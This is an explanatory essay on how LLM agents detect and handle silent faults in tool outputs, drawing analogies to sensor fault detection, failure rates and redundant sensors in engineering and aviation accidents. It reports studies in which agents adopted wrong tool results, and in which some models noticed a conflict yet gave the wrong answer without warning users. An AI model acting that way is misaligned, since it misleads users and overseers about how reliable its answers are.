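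Success rates for three agent frameworks running a GPT model on 118 tasks fell by 26 to 39 percentage points when the software altered results. Tao and Yin also tested different kinds of fault on nine combinations of model and framework. Average success was 59 percent with swapped labels, 58 percent with swapped ranks and 50 percent with totals multiplied by a wrong factor. A program can detect a wrong total by adding up the rows, but the agents did no better with wrong totals than with swaps.

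Whether an agent recovered depended on whether it got clean data when it looked again. In a controlled test on 24 tasks, agents answered correctly in 95 of 96 attempts when the second look returned clean data, but failed all 96 when it also returned corrupted labels. The tables in the main tests had at most 12 rows, so rereading them was far easier than rereading a real sales database would be.

### Rules learned from past outputs

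Most tools come without a list of invariants, and writing one for each tool takes time. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, let a program find them. It reads records of normal tool calls and keeps each rule that held every time, provided that it saw enough cases:

| Kind of rule | Cases needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated input | 2 calls | the flight number in the result is the one the agent asked for |
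| Positive number | 3 results | a price is above zero |
| Allowed categories | 4 results, with at most 8 different values | a currency is one of those seen before |
| Linear relation | 4 results, with at least 3 different values | one field is always a fixed multiple of another, plus a constant |
| Date order | 2 results | a start date is not after the end date |

The program also records which fields normally appear and what types they have. From 400 normal workflows, it built 15,041 rules in under two seconds without calling a language model.

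These rules are much weaker than conservation of mass. Three positive prices in a row don't rule out a negative one, which might be a legitimate refund. One alarm came from a learned rule that a shopping cart's subtotal is a linear function of its number of items. Such a rule can hold for a few examples, but a customer who buys items at different prices may well break it.

Even so, Panthi and Abdelfattah found that the rules flagged 79.6 percent of silent faults in ToolMaze, a benchmark that makes tools fail in the middle of a workflow. The rules also raised false alarms on 1.39 percent of correct results. Both figures come from workflows that the program had not learned from. False alarms add up because a workflow calls many tools, and 14 of 114 fault-free runs contained at least one. The value of an alarm also depends on how common faults are.

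When a result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves the result in place and attaches a note, which the agent may ignore. The note names the broken rule and lists tools the agent could call next, including the same tool again.

Four models from DeepSeek and Qwen each ran the same 80 workflows with silent faults. The notes raised their overall completion rate from 10.9 to 28.1 percent. With the notes, 62 runs that had previously failed succeeded, while 7 that had previously succeeded failed. A fifth model, from MiniMax, completed 20 of the 80 workflows with the notes, up from 5 without them. These are substantial gains from a simple program, although most runs still failed.

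### Faults that the learned rules missed

In most of these tests, the rules covered the kinds of fault that the benchmark creates. A separate test was less favourable. Panthi and Abdelfattah had an author who had not seen the rules write faults based on real incidents in a working agent system. Detection fell to 46 percent with one model and 45 percent with another. It varied greatly between faults, as these results for the first model show:

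| Fault | Detected |
|---|---|
| Values shifted into the wrong fields | 8 of 10 |
| Out-of-date status | 7 of 10 |
| Error page returned as content | 3 of 10 |
| One identifier replaced by another | 1 of 9 |
| Result cut short | 0 of 8 |

When fields shift, a word tends to end up where a number belongs, which breaks a type rule. A replaced identifier, like the name Harbour Street, is as well-formed as the right one, so it breaks no such rule. Overall, the monitor caught 83 percent of the faults in structured values but only 22 percent of those in plausible text.

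Recorded traffic from public tools suggests that few violations in practice involve numerical relations. The monitor flagged 0.80 percent of the responses it checked from 427 tools. Of 590 rule violations in those responses, 442 were unexpected or missing fields and only 2 were broken linear relations. Panthi and Abdelfattah didn't determine how many of the flagged responses were actually wrong. Some clearly were, such as one from an airport service that reported success but returned an error message as its data.

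### Why a broken payment total made no measurable difference

The closest equivalent to the flow balance came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an online shop. In a correct order, the net payment equals the total price of the items. Panthi and Abdelfattah broke this relation in what the agent read, ran 50 tasks with and without the monitor's notes, and found no gain. In a second version of the same tasks, they replaced the order's status with one outside the allowed set, and the notes helped considerably:

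| Fault | Completed without notes | Completed with notes | Rescued | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status outside the allowed set | 6 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 14 | 0 |
| Payment doesn't match the item total | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 9 | 9 |

The null result is probably due to the broken total rarely getting in the agents' way. Poor detection doesn't explain it, because the monitor had a rule for exactly this relation. An agent can cancel or exchange an item without knowing the right total, but an agent that reads an unknown status may not be able to tell whether it can still change the order. Agents completed 70 percent of the tasks despite the broken total, so the notes could rescue at most 15 tasks.

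With the notes, agents succeeded on 9 of those 15 tasks but failed 9 others that had gone well without them. Some agents may have overreacted to a warning that didn't affect their task, and some of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance variation between runs.

The test was also too small to rule out that balance checks help agents. With 50 tasks, it could reliably detect only differences of about 23 percentage points or more. A second model gained 6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

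The scoring probably understates their value, too. Like Kraishan's comparison, it covers only the final state of the records, so it misses a wrong total that an agent only quotes to a customer. In the test based on real incidents, wrong values spread to a later tool call or the final answer in about one in five of the runs where Panthi and Abdelfattah could trace them. About two thirds of those runs still counted as complete.

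### The alarm and the list of alternatives

In the flow example, the balances show that a meter is faulty, identify which one, and supply a replacement value. A broken rule about a tool output usually shows only that something is wrong. If a price is negative, for example, the rule doesn't give the correct price.

This may explain a surprising result from Panthi and Abdelfattah. They attached a general warning to every tool result, either alone or with the list of alternative tools. Two models ran 57 workflows each. Together they completed 29 of 114 with no warning, 30 with the warning alone, and 43 with the warning and the list, so the list accounted for nearly all of the gain.

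Naming the broken rule, however, had no clear benefit. When both notes included the list, agents completed 40 of 114 workflows with a note that named the rule and 43 with one that only advised caution. The comparison could have missed an effect smaller than about 18 points.

The rules are still useful for deciding when to warn. In one comparison, attaching a warning to every result produced about 600 warnings per model, while warning only after a broken rule produced fewer than 100. But consistency checks will probably help little unless the agent has another way to get the value. A second source supplies the replacement value, as the flow balances did for $F_3$.

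### The model's own expectation as a check

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about the world, so it can often roughly predict what a tool should return. That prediction could take the place of the flow balance, and the residual would be the difference between the prediction and the tool's output.

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with a broken calculator. The models received 300 short arithmetic problems, each with a wrong result made by changing a digit, shifting the magnitude or flipping the sign. They often copied the wrong result and made up a justification for it. Their accuracy fell up to 47 percent below their best results without any tool.

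When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, a short warning that the tool could be wrong raised its accuracy from 46 to 81 percent. But in Kraishan's later experiment, an instruction to check each result made practically no difference to two Claude models. The difference in tasks may be part of the reason, since a model can redo a sum but can't work out a customer's account balance.

Models also found errors more easily in problems they could solve without the calculator. For answers above a million, all five models rejected far fewer wrong results. Yet the larger models caught most errors even in problems they had failed to solve, which shows that even a partial expectation of the answer can be useful. Sun and colleagues give the example of a person who can't multiply 120 by 131 mentally but still knows that the answer is above 10,000 and ends in zero.

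These models are now old, but a much larger experiment found the same tendency in newer ones. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools: a web search, a code executor for arithmetic, and a second language model that summarised documents. They altered the tools' results and counted how often the wrong content reached the final answer. They also made a separate count for questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool:

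| Tool | Plausible wrong results adopted | Adopted despite a correct answer without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second language model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The cases in the right-hand column are more worrying because the models knew enough to check the results well. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading altered search results. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of the wrong results. Even when they had known the answer, they adopted the wrong result in 33 to 40 percent of cases.

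Whether a model accepts a value can depend more on the value's source than on its content. Six models adopted 40.2 percent of wrong calculations from the code executor, but only 1.8 percent when the user supplied the same numbers. The models could evidently detect the errors, but tended to defer to the tool. For search results, the source made little difference.

Two Qwen models mentioned the conflict in about nine out of ten runs in which they went on to give the code executor's wrong answer, and they usually mentioned the right value too. Across all models, only 4.2 percent of final answers that used a wrong result from the search or code tool warned the user. In a plant, a residual above the threshold sets off the alarm automatically, but these agents had no automatic step that turned a conflict mentioned in a run into a corrected answer or a warning.

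In other studies, models often did not follow tool outputs that conflicted with their own conclusions. *When to Trust Tools? (2026)* examined more than 32,000 cases in which models used a tool to solve mathematics problems. Between 40 and 60 percent of the wrong answers contained a conflict between the model's reasoning and the tool's output, and in more than half of the conflicts the model trusted its own reasoning. *ToolGate (2026)* covers agents that answer questions about images. When the agent was right and the tool was wrong, the tool's output changed the agent's answer to a wrong one in only 43 of 309 cases, though two rounds of automatic labelling often disagreed about which outputs were wrong. An image agent can look at the picture again, which gives it evidence that a model relying on memory does not have.

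Models don't seem to have a reliable way to decide how much weight to give a tool's output relative to their own memory, so the problem goes beyond trusting tools too much. An engineer weighs meter readings by the known noise of each meter, but nobody has a comparable figure for a model's memory.

Simply telling models to use their knowledge can make them less accurate when tool results are correct. Yang and colleagues instructed six models to compare tool results with what they already knew. In web searches, the models adopted wrong results less often (67.6 percent, down from 75.4), but their accuracy with correct results also fell, from 94.2 to 90.9 percent. Since most search results are presumably correct, the instruction could easily do more harm than good.

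### Why the check is weakest where the tool is most needed

An agent usually calls a tool because it doesn't know something, and what it doesn't know it can't check from memory. Suppose that a model's estimate of some quantity has a standard deviation of $\sigma_m$, and that a working tool is almost exact. The residual then has a standard deviation of about $\sigma_m$ as well, and a check with a threshold of two standard deviations catches an error $e$ reliably only if

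$$|e| \gg 2\sigma_m$$

For example, a model might estimate a town's population at 50,000, with a standard deviation of 10,000. A check that allows two standard deviations would pass any tool output between 30,000 and 70,000. If the user needs the figure to the nearest thousand, the agent has good reason to call the tool but can't check its answer to that precision. If the model's standard deviation were only 300, the check would work well, but the agent would hardly need the tool.

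Yang and colleagues' results fit this argument. Models adopted wrong search results more often for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change. They also adopted false claims about papers more often when the papers were published after the models' training data ended.

Their averages allow a rough estimate of the difference that knowledge makes. The models answered 54.7 percent of the search questions correctly without a tool, and adopted 56.4 percent of the wrong results on questions they knew. If $a$ is the adoption rate on the other questions, then

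$$0.547 \times 56.4 + 0.453 \times a \approx 68.0$$

which gives $a \approx 82$ percent. A model without the relevant knowledge thus accepted a plausible wrong result about four times out of five.

Expectations still help against gross errors. When search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the German chancellor, models adopted it in 12.6 percent of cases. A range check with wide limits similarly catches a population figure of 5 million but not one of 62,000.

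The argument also has an exception for answers that are hard to find but easy to check. An agent may be unable to factor a large number, but it can multiply two factors returned by a tool and compare the product with the number. It can similarly check a solution to an equation or a route through a maze. In these cases, the exact relation between the question and the answer is as good a check as a flow balance.

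There is no such relation to check when an agent looks up a fact. The chain's database records Mill Lane's October sales, but the model's training data never included them. The model can estimate roughly what a shop might sell in a month, but it has no information that makes Mill Lane's figure a more plausible answer than Harbour Street's.

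## Failure rates, noise and repeated sampling

To diagnose the faulty flow meter, the engineer had to know how noisy the meters were, which set the alarm threshold, and that they seldom fail, which made one faulty meter a better explanation than two. Engineers learn such facts by watching many similar instruments. Hardly anyone knows how noisy a tool is or how often it fails, and the faults that tools usually have make this hard to find out.

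### What an engineer knows before a sensor fails

A manufacturer can put 1,000 copies of a thermometer in a bath of known temperature and record each reading. The spread of the readings gives the distribution of errors. If the thermometers stay in the bath for a year, the same test measures their drift, and the ones that break show which kinds of failure are common.

The test also gives a failure rate:

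$$\lambda = \frac{\text{number of failures}}{\text{total hours of operation}}$$

If 1,000 thermometers run for 10,000 hours each and 5 of them fail, the failure rate $\lambda$ is 5 per 10 million hours, or $5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. A plant with 200 of these thermometers would have about 0.9 failures a year on average.

A single failure rate $\lambda$ is accurate only while failures arrive steadily. Engineers describe a product's life with a "bathtub curve", in which failures are common at first because of manufacturing defects, then rare and steady for years, then common again as parts wear out. $\lambda$ describes the flat middle of the curve. Applying it to the thermometer in the plant also assumes that this thermometer is the same product as the ones tested in the bath.

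### Random and systematic faults

Some faults don't follow such a curve. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, separates random hardware failures from systematic failures. Morgan (2018) quotes its definitions in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can remove it. The ILO Encyclopaedia gives wear and tear as an example of a cause of random failures, and mistakes in specification and design as examples of causes of systematic failures. A thermocouple that has come loose from its surface has a random fault, while a program that converts Fahrenheit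 to Celsius with the wrong formula has a systematic one.

According to exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, the committees behind the safety standards decided to count only random failures in the failure-rate analysis, because they reasoned that a change could fix a systematic failure permanently. Rajaram (2020) explains that chip makers therefore have numerical targets for random failures and a rigorous development process for systematic ones. A wrong formula has no meaningful failure rate per hour, because it gives a wrong result every time somebody uses it.

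The boundary between random and systematic failures is open to dispute. Morgan finds the definition of random failure incomplete, citing stray photons that change a bit in memory although nothing has worn out. Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?* raises the opposite doubt, that failures classed as random may really be systematic, but repeats the advice to treat every failure in the field as random until proven otherwise. This is the cautious choice because random failures count towards the failure rate.

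Most wrong tool outputs are systematic. Software doesn't wear out. A stale cache returns the same old value to every request until it expires. If a provider renames a field, the old field is missing from every later response. The outdated list of store numbers gives the agent Harbour Street instead of Mill Lane each time it asks.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent 219 deliberately altered requests to commercial services from 27 vendors. One service searches for people by job and company size. A search for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees found 28,417 people when the range was written in the vendor's format, "51,200". With "51-200", the service reported no error but found 160,884 people, the same number as with no range at all, so it had ignored the filter.

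The way a vendor documented a parameter predicted whether a bad value would cause a silent fault. When the schema contained a machine-checkable rule, bad values produced an error in all 111 cases. When the rule appeared only in a written description, the request failed silently in 44 of 61 cases. Li and colleagues also gave ordinary search tasks to 12 language models. When a description listed only some examples of the allowed values, the models got the value wrong in all 88 attempts. After the researchers put the full list in the schema, the models made no such errors in 89 attempts. This fault occurred every time until the design changed, which closely fits the definition of a systematic failure.

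*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports at least one silent fault in 11 of 15 public research APIs. Most of the 11 ignored a filter if its name was slightly wrong and returned the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large.

A record of faults in daily use points the same way. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes 22 incidents in a personal-assistant agent that ran continuously, each of which stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days:

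| Cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A skipped deployment step, or a diagnostic tool that didn't work | 8 |
| An error message that the software discarded or stripped of its cause | 5 |
| A wrong assumption in the design | 4 |
| A language model that turned errors in its input into a plausible report | 4 |
| A quirk of the operating system or other environment | 1 |

Wu audited 15 incidents and left out immediately obvious failures, so a dead disk would not be on the list. The system's automatic checks had prevented none of the 15, but would now block a repeat of 87 percent of them. A check written after the first incident catches the second because a systematic fault comes back in the same form.

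Language models bring back some randomness. In one of Wu's incidents, a program relied on a model's output having a fixed number of lines, and the model occasionally left one out. The design fault was systematic, but nobody could predict which run would trigger it.

Modern sensors share much of this problem, because many of them contain software. The air-data unit on flight 72 was a computer. A bug in a sensor's program is present in every copy, so testing 1,000 copies under the same conditions finds little more than testing one. The sensor engineer still has two advantages. The physical parts have a measurable failure rate, and the program stays the same until the engineer installs a new version, whereas the provider of a web service can change it without notice.

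### How often an alarm is right

The fault rate also determines how much an alarm is worth. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that are faulty, $d$ the share of faulty outputs that a detector flags, and $f$ the share of correct outputs that it flags by mistake. The probability that a flagged output is really faulty is

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

The learned rules of Panthi and Abdelfattah had $d = 0.796$ and $f = 0.0139$ on their benchmark. For 100,000 outputs, these rates give:

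| Faulty outputs | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | 1,389 | 5% |
| 1% | 796 | 1,376 | 37% |
| 10% | 7,960 | 1,251 | 86% |

The detector is the same in every row. When faults are rare, correct outputs are so numerous that the small fraction flagged by mistake accounts for most of the alarms. An alarm is more likely right than wrong only if more than about 1.7 percent of outputs are faulty. At a fault rate of 0.1 percent, an agent that discards every flagged output loses 17 correct outputs for each faulty one it removes.

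Most other detectors do far worse on this measure, because they raise more false alarms. The table below assumes that 1 percent of outputs are faulty:

| Detector | Faulty flagged | Correct flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | 79.6% | 1.39% | 37% |
| Panthi and Abdelfattah's earlier schema check | 55% | 18% | 3% |
| Dip and colleagues' language-model judge | 82.4% | 13.9% | 6% |
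| Agents without help, in Kraishan's trials | 58.8% | 26.8% | 2% |

The comparison is rough because the tests used different tasks and the judge rated whole runs instead of single outputs. Still, although the judge caught slightly more faults than the learned rules did, its alarms would be right only about a sixth as often as theirs. When faults are rare, a designer gains more by reducing false alarms than by catching a few more faults.

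Estimating $p$ is the hard part. Li and colleagues decline to estimate how often commercial APIs fail silently, because the answer would depend mostly on which services they had sampled. A designer could check a tool's outputs by hand, but if $n$ randomly chosen outputs are all correct, the designer can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the fault rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 checks, and the provider's next update can invalidate the result.

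Even this figure is optimistic when faults are systematic, because such faults depend on the request. A tool might answer 3,000 questions about October's sales correctly and fail on every question about a month in which a store closed. The 3,000 checks measure the fault rate only for the requests in the sample, and an agent may soon send different ones.

The false-alarm rate also varies between sets of tools. Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor flagged a smaller share of all responses in the recorded traffic from public tools than of correct responses on the benchmark.

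Dip and colleagues use a cautious estimate for learned rules. If a rule has held in all of $n$ clean examples, they take its false-alarm rate to be

$$\hat f = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

A rule learned from 4 examples has an estimated rate of 17 percent, and a rule needs 98 examples to reach 1 percent. None of the learned rules in the tests reached 1 percent.

### Filtering over time

A working sensor gives a faulty reading far less often than once in a thousand, so by the same arithmetic almost every sensor alarm should be false. Engineers avoid this by waiting for more readings. Suppose that a controller reads a sensor 100 times a second and that a check wrongly flags 1.39 percent of good readings. If a single flagged reading set off the alarm, there would be more than one false alarm a second. If the engineer requires five flagged readings in a row, the chance that five good readings will do it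 is

$$0.0139^5 \approx 5 \times 10^{-10}$$

which works out at one false alarm in about 220 days. The delay is short. If the sensor really has failed and the check flags 79.6 percent of its readings, five in a row will come up after about a tenth of a second on average.

Averaging $n$ readings with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ reduces the standard deviation to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so 100 readings reduce the noise to a tenth.

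Both calculations assume that errors in successive readings are independent and that the plant changes slowly enough to allow time for repeated readings. Neither removes bias, because bias is the same in every reading.

An agent often calls a tool only once, so it has no series of outputs to filter. It could call the tool again, but the second output is rarely independent of the first. A stale cache returns the same old value twice. A correct but unusual value looks just as unusual the second time, and Dip and colleagues found that false alarms from learned rules repeat when the harness checks again.

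They also tested the simplest form of repetition, which they call blind retry, where the harness sends every call twice and gives the agent the second response. On their own benchmark, where each fault repeats, agents gave wrong answers in 74.4 percent of faulty runs with blind retry and 74.0 percent without it. On nine real APIs with a mistake in the documentation, the figures were 89.5 and 89.8 percent. Repetition also has side effects when a tool does more than read. On a benchmark with action tools, blind retry repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run on average.

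Repeating a call is more useful for telling a brief fault from a lasting one. One vendor in Li and colleagues' study returned the same error code for a bad request as for too many requests in a short time. The researchers spaced out their requests and repeated each one that had failed, since a bad request fails again but one that was only sent too soon goes through.

### Brief and lasting faults

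In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how agents cope with each kind of fault, using ToolMaze, a benchmark that Panthi and Abdelfattah also used. It contains 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without a fault and once in each of four faulty versions, in which the fault is either loud or silent and either transient (affecting only the first call to the tool) or permanent (affecting every call).

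An agent can overcome a transient fault by calling the tool again, but if the fault is permanent, it has to find another route to the result, or stop and report the problem if there is none. Every model receives the same wrong response at the same point in a task, so differences between models don't come from some of them getting easier faults by chance.

Zhu and colleagues ran nine models with an ordinary prompt and again with a warning that tools might fail or return unexpected data. Without any fault, the three models below completed 70 to 77 percent of the tasks. With faults, they completed these percentages:

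| Model | Warning | Loud, transient | Loud, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 49 | 27 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 76 | 40 | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | no | 60 | 30 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 65 | 43 | 43 | 34 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | no | 68 | 35 | 12 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | yes | 71 | 47 | 26 | 20 |

Loud faults did much more harm when they lasted. Without the warning, the models completed 22 to 33 percentage points more tasks with transient loud faults than with permanent ones. For silent faults, the difference was at most about 2 points in either direction. A silent transient fault is gone by the second call, but an agent that hasn't noticed it has no reason to call again. In the runs that Zhu and colleagues describe in detail, failing models typically accepted the corrupted output and passed it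 on to the next tool.

The blind-retry experiment supports this explanation, because blind retry makes the second call automatically. With it, agents completed 60.4 percent of the ToolMaze workflows with silent transient faults, at least as many as the 54.2 percent they completed without faults. Dip and colleagues' own method reached 47.6 percent, although they had predicted it would do better than blind retry. Repeating a call therefore works well for transient faults but does not help with permanent ones, and nobody knows which kind a silent fault is before the second call.

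With the warning, the models completed more tasks in every faulty condition, and a small advantage appeared for silent transient faults. These runs all contained a fault, so they don't show how the warning affects an agent whose tools are working.

Real silent faults are probably harder to notice than these, which Zhu and colleagues designed to be detectable by common sense. Typical examples are a city temperature of −50 °C, Tokyo's weather in response to a question about Beijing, and a record last updated before it was created. A wrong but plausible store name would not meet their criterion.

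Increasing model size alone may not solve the problem. Among the six models with published weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a success rate 17.9 percentage points higher on tasks without faults, but a rate of recovery from faults only 4.9 points higher. Six models is a small sample for this estimate, and all the models tested predate the strongest ones of late 2026.

### A tool as a noisy channel

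Some researchers have taken the sensor analogy literally and written down a noise model for tools or for language. Di Gioia (2026), in *Cognitive Friction*, treats an agent's tools as channels with random noise. The agent has a list of hypotheses, such as possible diagnoses, and wants to know which one, $\theta$, is true. While it queries tool $u$, its accumulated observations $Y$ change according to

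$$dY_t = h(\theta, u)\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t$$

Here $h(\theta, u)$ is the signal the tool should give if $\theta$ is true, and $\sigma\,dW_t$ is Gaussian noise of fixed strength. The agent keeps querying as long as it expects to learn enough to justify the time and network load. In simulations of medical diagnosis and network security, an agent using this rule scored 36 and 33 points higher than simpler agents, on scores that fall as time passes.

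The model gives a sensible answer to when an agent should stop querying a tool if the noise is random. Di Gioia calls the continuous version idealised. The equation has no term for a tool that is wrong in the same way each time, so in the model more queries always increase certainty.

A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that an agent has narrowed October's top store down to Mill Lane or Harbour Street, with even odds, and believes that the sales database is right nine times out of ten. The database returns Harbour Street, so the odds in its favour become 9 to 1. The agent asks twice more and gets the same answer. If it treats the three answers as independent, the odds become

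$$9 \times 9 \times 9 = 729 \text{ to } 1$$

and it is 99.9 percent sure. But all three answers came from the same outdated list, so the second and third added nothing. The odds should have stayed at 9 to 1.

### Calibrated noise models for language

A noise model for language can work if somebody fits it to data. Naveen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language as a Sensor* for a robot that looks for an object after a person tells it something like "I left my backpack on the table". The robot has a map that shows the furniture but not the backpack. The person's sentence leaves uncertain which table they mean and where on that table the backpack is.

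Their method handles the two separately. A language model lists the candidate places $h_i$ and gives each a weight $w_i$. A second model, which the researchers trained for this purpose, predicts a position $\mu_i$ and a spread $\Sigma_i$ for each candidate. Together they give a probability for every point $m$ in the room:

$$P(m \mid \text{sentence}) = \sum_i w_i \, \mathcal{N}(m;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

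The robot combines this estimate with what its camera sees. The camera updates the result with every frame, while each sentence updates it once.

An estimate is calibrated if its errors are, on average, as large as predicted. Naveen and colleagues measure this by dividing the squared error by the predicted variance, a ratio that should average 3 in three dimensions. Their trained model scored 1.8 in familiar scenes and 3.4 in new ones. An ordinary language model that predicted the positions and spreads itself scored 72 and 172, so its errors were about five and eight times as large as its predicted spreads implied.

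They then compared five versions of the robot's belief on the same camera recordings. The score is the logarithm of the probability at the true location relative to a uniform guess over the whole space, so zero means no better than guessing:

| Source of the language estimate | Camera saw the object (44 runs) | Camera never saw it (10 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| None, camera only | −0.60 | −5.20 |
| Language model, whole estimate at once | −6.22 | −1.15 |
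| Language model, one estimate per candidate place | −1.85 | −2.93 |
| Vision-language model, one estimate per candidate place | −2.26 | −4.89 |
| Trained and calibrated model | 3.77 | 1.65 |

In the larger group of runs, calibrated language greatly improved the robot's belief, but each overconfident estimate left the robot worse off than it was with no language. An overconfident estimate rules out the true location too firmly for later camera images to correct it.

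The harm from overconfidence is less clear than the first column suggests. In the ten runs where the camera never saw the object, the overconfident estimates scored better than the camera alone, although ten runs is a small sample. Even in the other 44 runs, the overconfident estimates put an average of 5 to 13 percent of the probability on the true location, compared with 0.6 percent for the camera alone. They score badly because the scoring is logarithmic, which penalises confident mistakes very heavily. That penalty is too harsh for a robot that can look on another table, but it seems about right for an agent that is about to send a payment.

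The researchers could calibrate the model because a backpack has a position in metres and they knew the true one. They used a dataset of more than 21,000 descriptions of objects in scanned rooms, and during training they could penalise the model for each error and each misplaced certainty. A simpler repair, multiplying the ordinary language model's spreads by a factor fitted to known examples, transferred poorly to new scenes. The score fell from 72 to about 4 in familiar scenes, close to the ideal of 3, but was still between 8 and 10 in new ones.

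Miyoshi, Inoue and Fujimoto (2025), in *Language-Aided State Estimation*, relied on similar conditions to estimate the water level in an irrigation canal from people's messages. For each of 51 water levels, they asked about 50 people what they would post online if they saw a river that full. One answer for a level of 98 percent was "Almost flooding this is scary!" The survey produced 2,454 messages, each paired with a water level. They used these pairs to train a program to estimate how likely each range of levels is for a given message. They also had a mathematical model of how water moves along the canal, so an estimate at one point helped them estimate the level at others.

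Most tool outputs offer nothing as convenient as a position or a water level. For a thermometer with Gaussian errors, the noise model consists of two numbers, the bias and the standard deviation. For the top-selling store, it would have to give the probability of each wrong name for each right one. With 40 stores, that makes

$$40 \times 39 = 1{,}560$$

separate probabilities, and estimating them takes many queries with known answers. While the outdated list is in use, most of these probabilities are simply 0 or 1, and when somebody corrects the list, they all change at once.

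A company that calls the same tool thousands of times a day could estimate one overall fault rate by checking a random sample of the outputs against the original records, and that rate is enough for the alarm calculation. The company would have to start a new sample whenever the tool or the mix of requests changed, and providers don't always announce their changes.

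## Redundant sensors and one-of-a-kind data sources

Even an accurate fault rate doesn't show which outputs are wrong. Engineers often find the wrong ones by installing several sensors for the same quantity and comparing their readings. If two sensors disagree, one is faulty, but the engineer can't tell which. With three, the engineer can identify the faulty one because the other two still agree, and can use their value.

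An agent can collect extra answers by calling a second tool, opening more web pages or asking several models. The extra answers help only if they aren't all wrong at the same time. Many of the sources agents use copy one another, and some facts have only one source.

### Two out of three

Suppose that each of three sensors is faulty with probability $q$, independently of the others, and that the controller uses the value on which at least two agree. The vote fails if two sensors are faulty, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

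$$P = 3q^2(1-q) + q^3 = 3q^2 - 2q^3$$

With $q = 0.01$, the vote among three mediocre sensors fails with a probability of about 0.0003, which is about 1/30 the failure rate of a single sensor.

Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's failures have a common cause, such as a power cut, that disables all three. The common cause occurs with probability $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$. The remaining failures are independent and have a probability of 0.009 per sensor, so

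$$P \approx 0.001 + 3(0.009)^2 - 2(0.009)^3 \approx 0.0012$$

The vote now fails four times as often, although each sensor is as reliable as before. Adding more sensors hardly helps:

| Arrangement | All failures independent | A tenth of failures from a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Three sensors, majority vote | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| Five sensors, majority vote | 0.00001 | 0.0010 |

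Adding a fourth and fifth sensor makes the vote another 30 times more reliable if the sensors fail independently, but with a common cause, the failure probability can't fall below 0.001 however many sensors the engineer buys.

### Two accidents with three sensors

Adding a third sensor of the same type is straightforward because the design, spare parts and training already exist. But identical sensors on one aircraft share a design, the weather and the people who clean them, so a single problem can make several fail at once, as two accidents show.

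On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic at high altitude. It measured its airspeed with three Pitot probes, tubes that face the oncoming air. In some clouds, ice crystals enter a probe faster than its heater can melt them. The crystals block the probe, usually for a minute or two, and the airspeed reading can then show 97 knots when it should show 272.

The A330's flight control computers normally use the median of the three airspeeds. If one deviates too far from the others, they discard it and average the remaining two. If those two then differ too much, the computers reject them as well and switch to a control law with fewer protections.

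On flight 447, the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the standby instrument began showing a wrong speed a few moments later. The autopilot disconnected. The pilots could still have flown the aircraft safely without airspeed readings, but they raised the nose, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

The vote did reveal that the speeds were unreliable, but it might not have if two probes had frozen in exactly the same way. With readings of 97, 97 and 272, the median is 97 and the healthy probe looks like the faulty one. The A330 has a separate check for such cases. Its computers also change the control law if the voted airspeed falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

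In the second accident, two faulty sensors agreed. XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320, was on a test flight in November 2008 before its return to its owner. According to *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, two of its angle-of-attack sensors stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet and stayed in the same position until the end of the flight. The crew later tested the automatic stall protection, lost control and crashed into the sea, and all seven people on board died.

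The failures had a common cause. Flight Safety Foundation explains that workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without properly shielding the sensors, and that water entered at least two of the three and later froze. The crew were testing one of the aircraft's protections, which the frozen sensors had already disabled. BOAC (2010), a contributor to a pilots' forum, quotes the investigators' finding that the blockage "at identical values had inhibited the functioning of these protections".

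In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A321 froze. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* explains that the flight computer disregarded the third, which was working, because it treated two similar values as the correct ones. The frozen sensors showed 4.5°, just above the limit of 4.2° at that speed, so the stall protection lowered the nose when the crew disengaged the autopilot. European regulators responded with an emergency directive.

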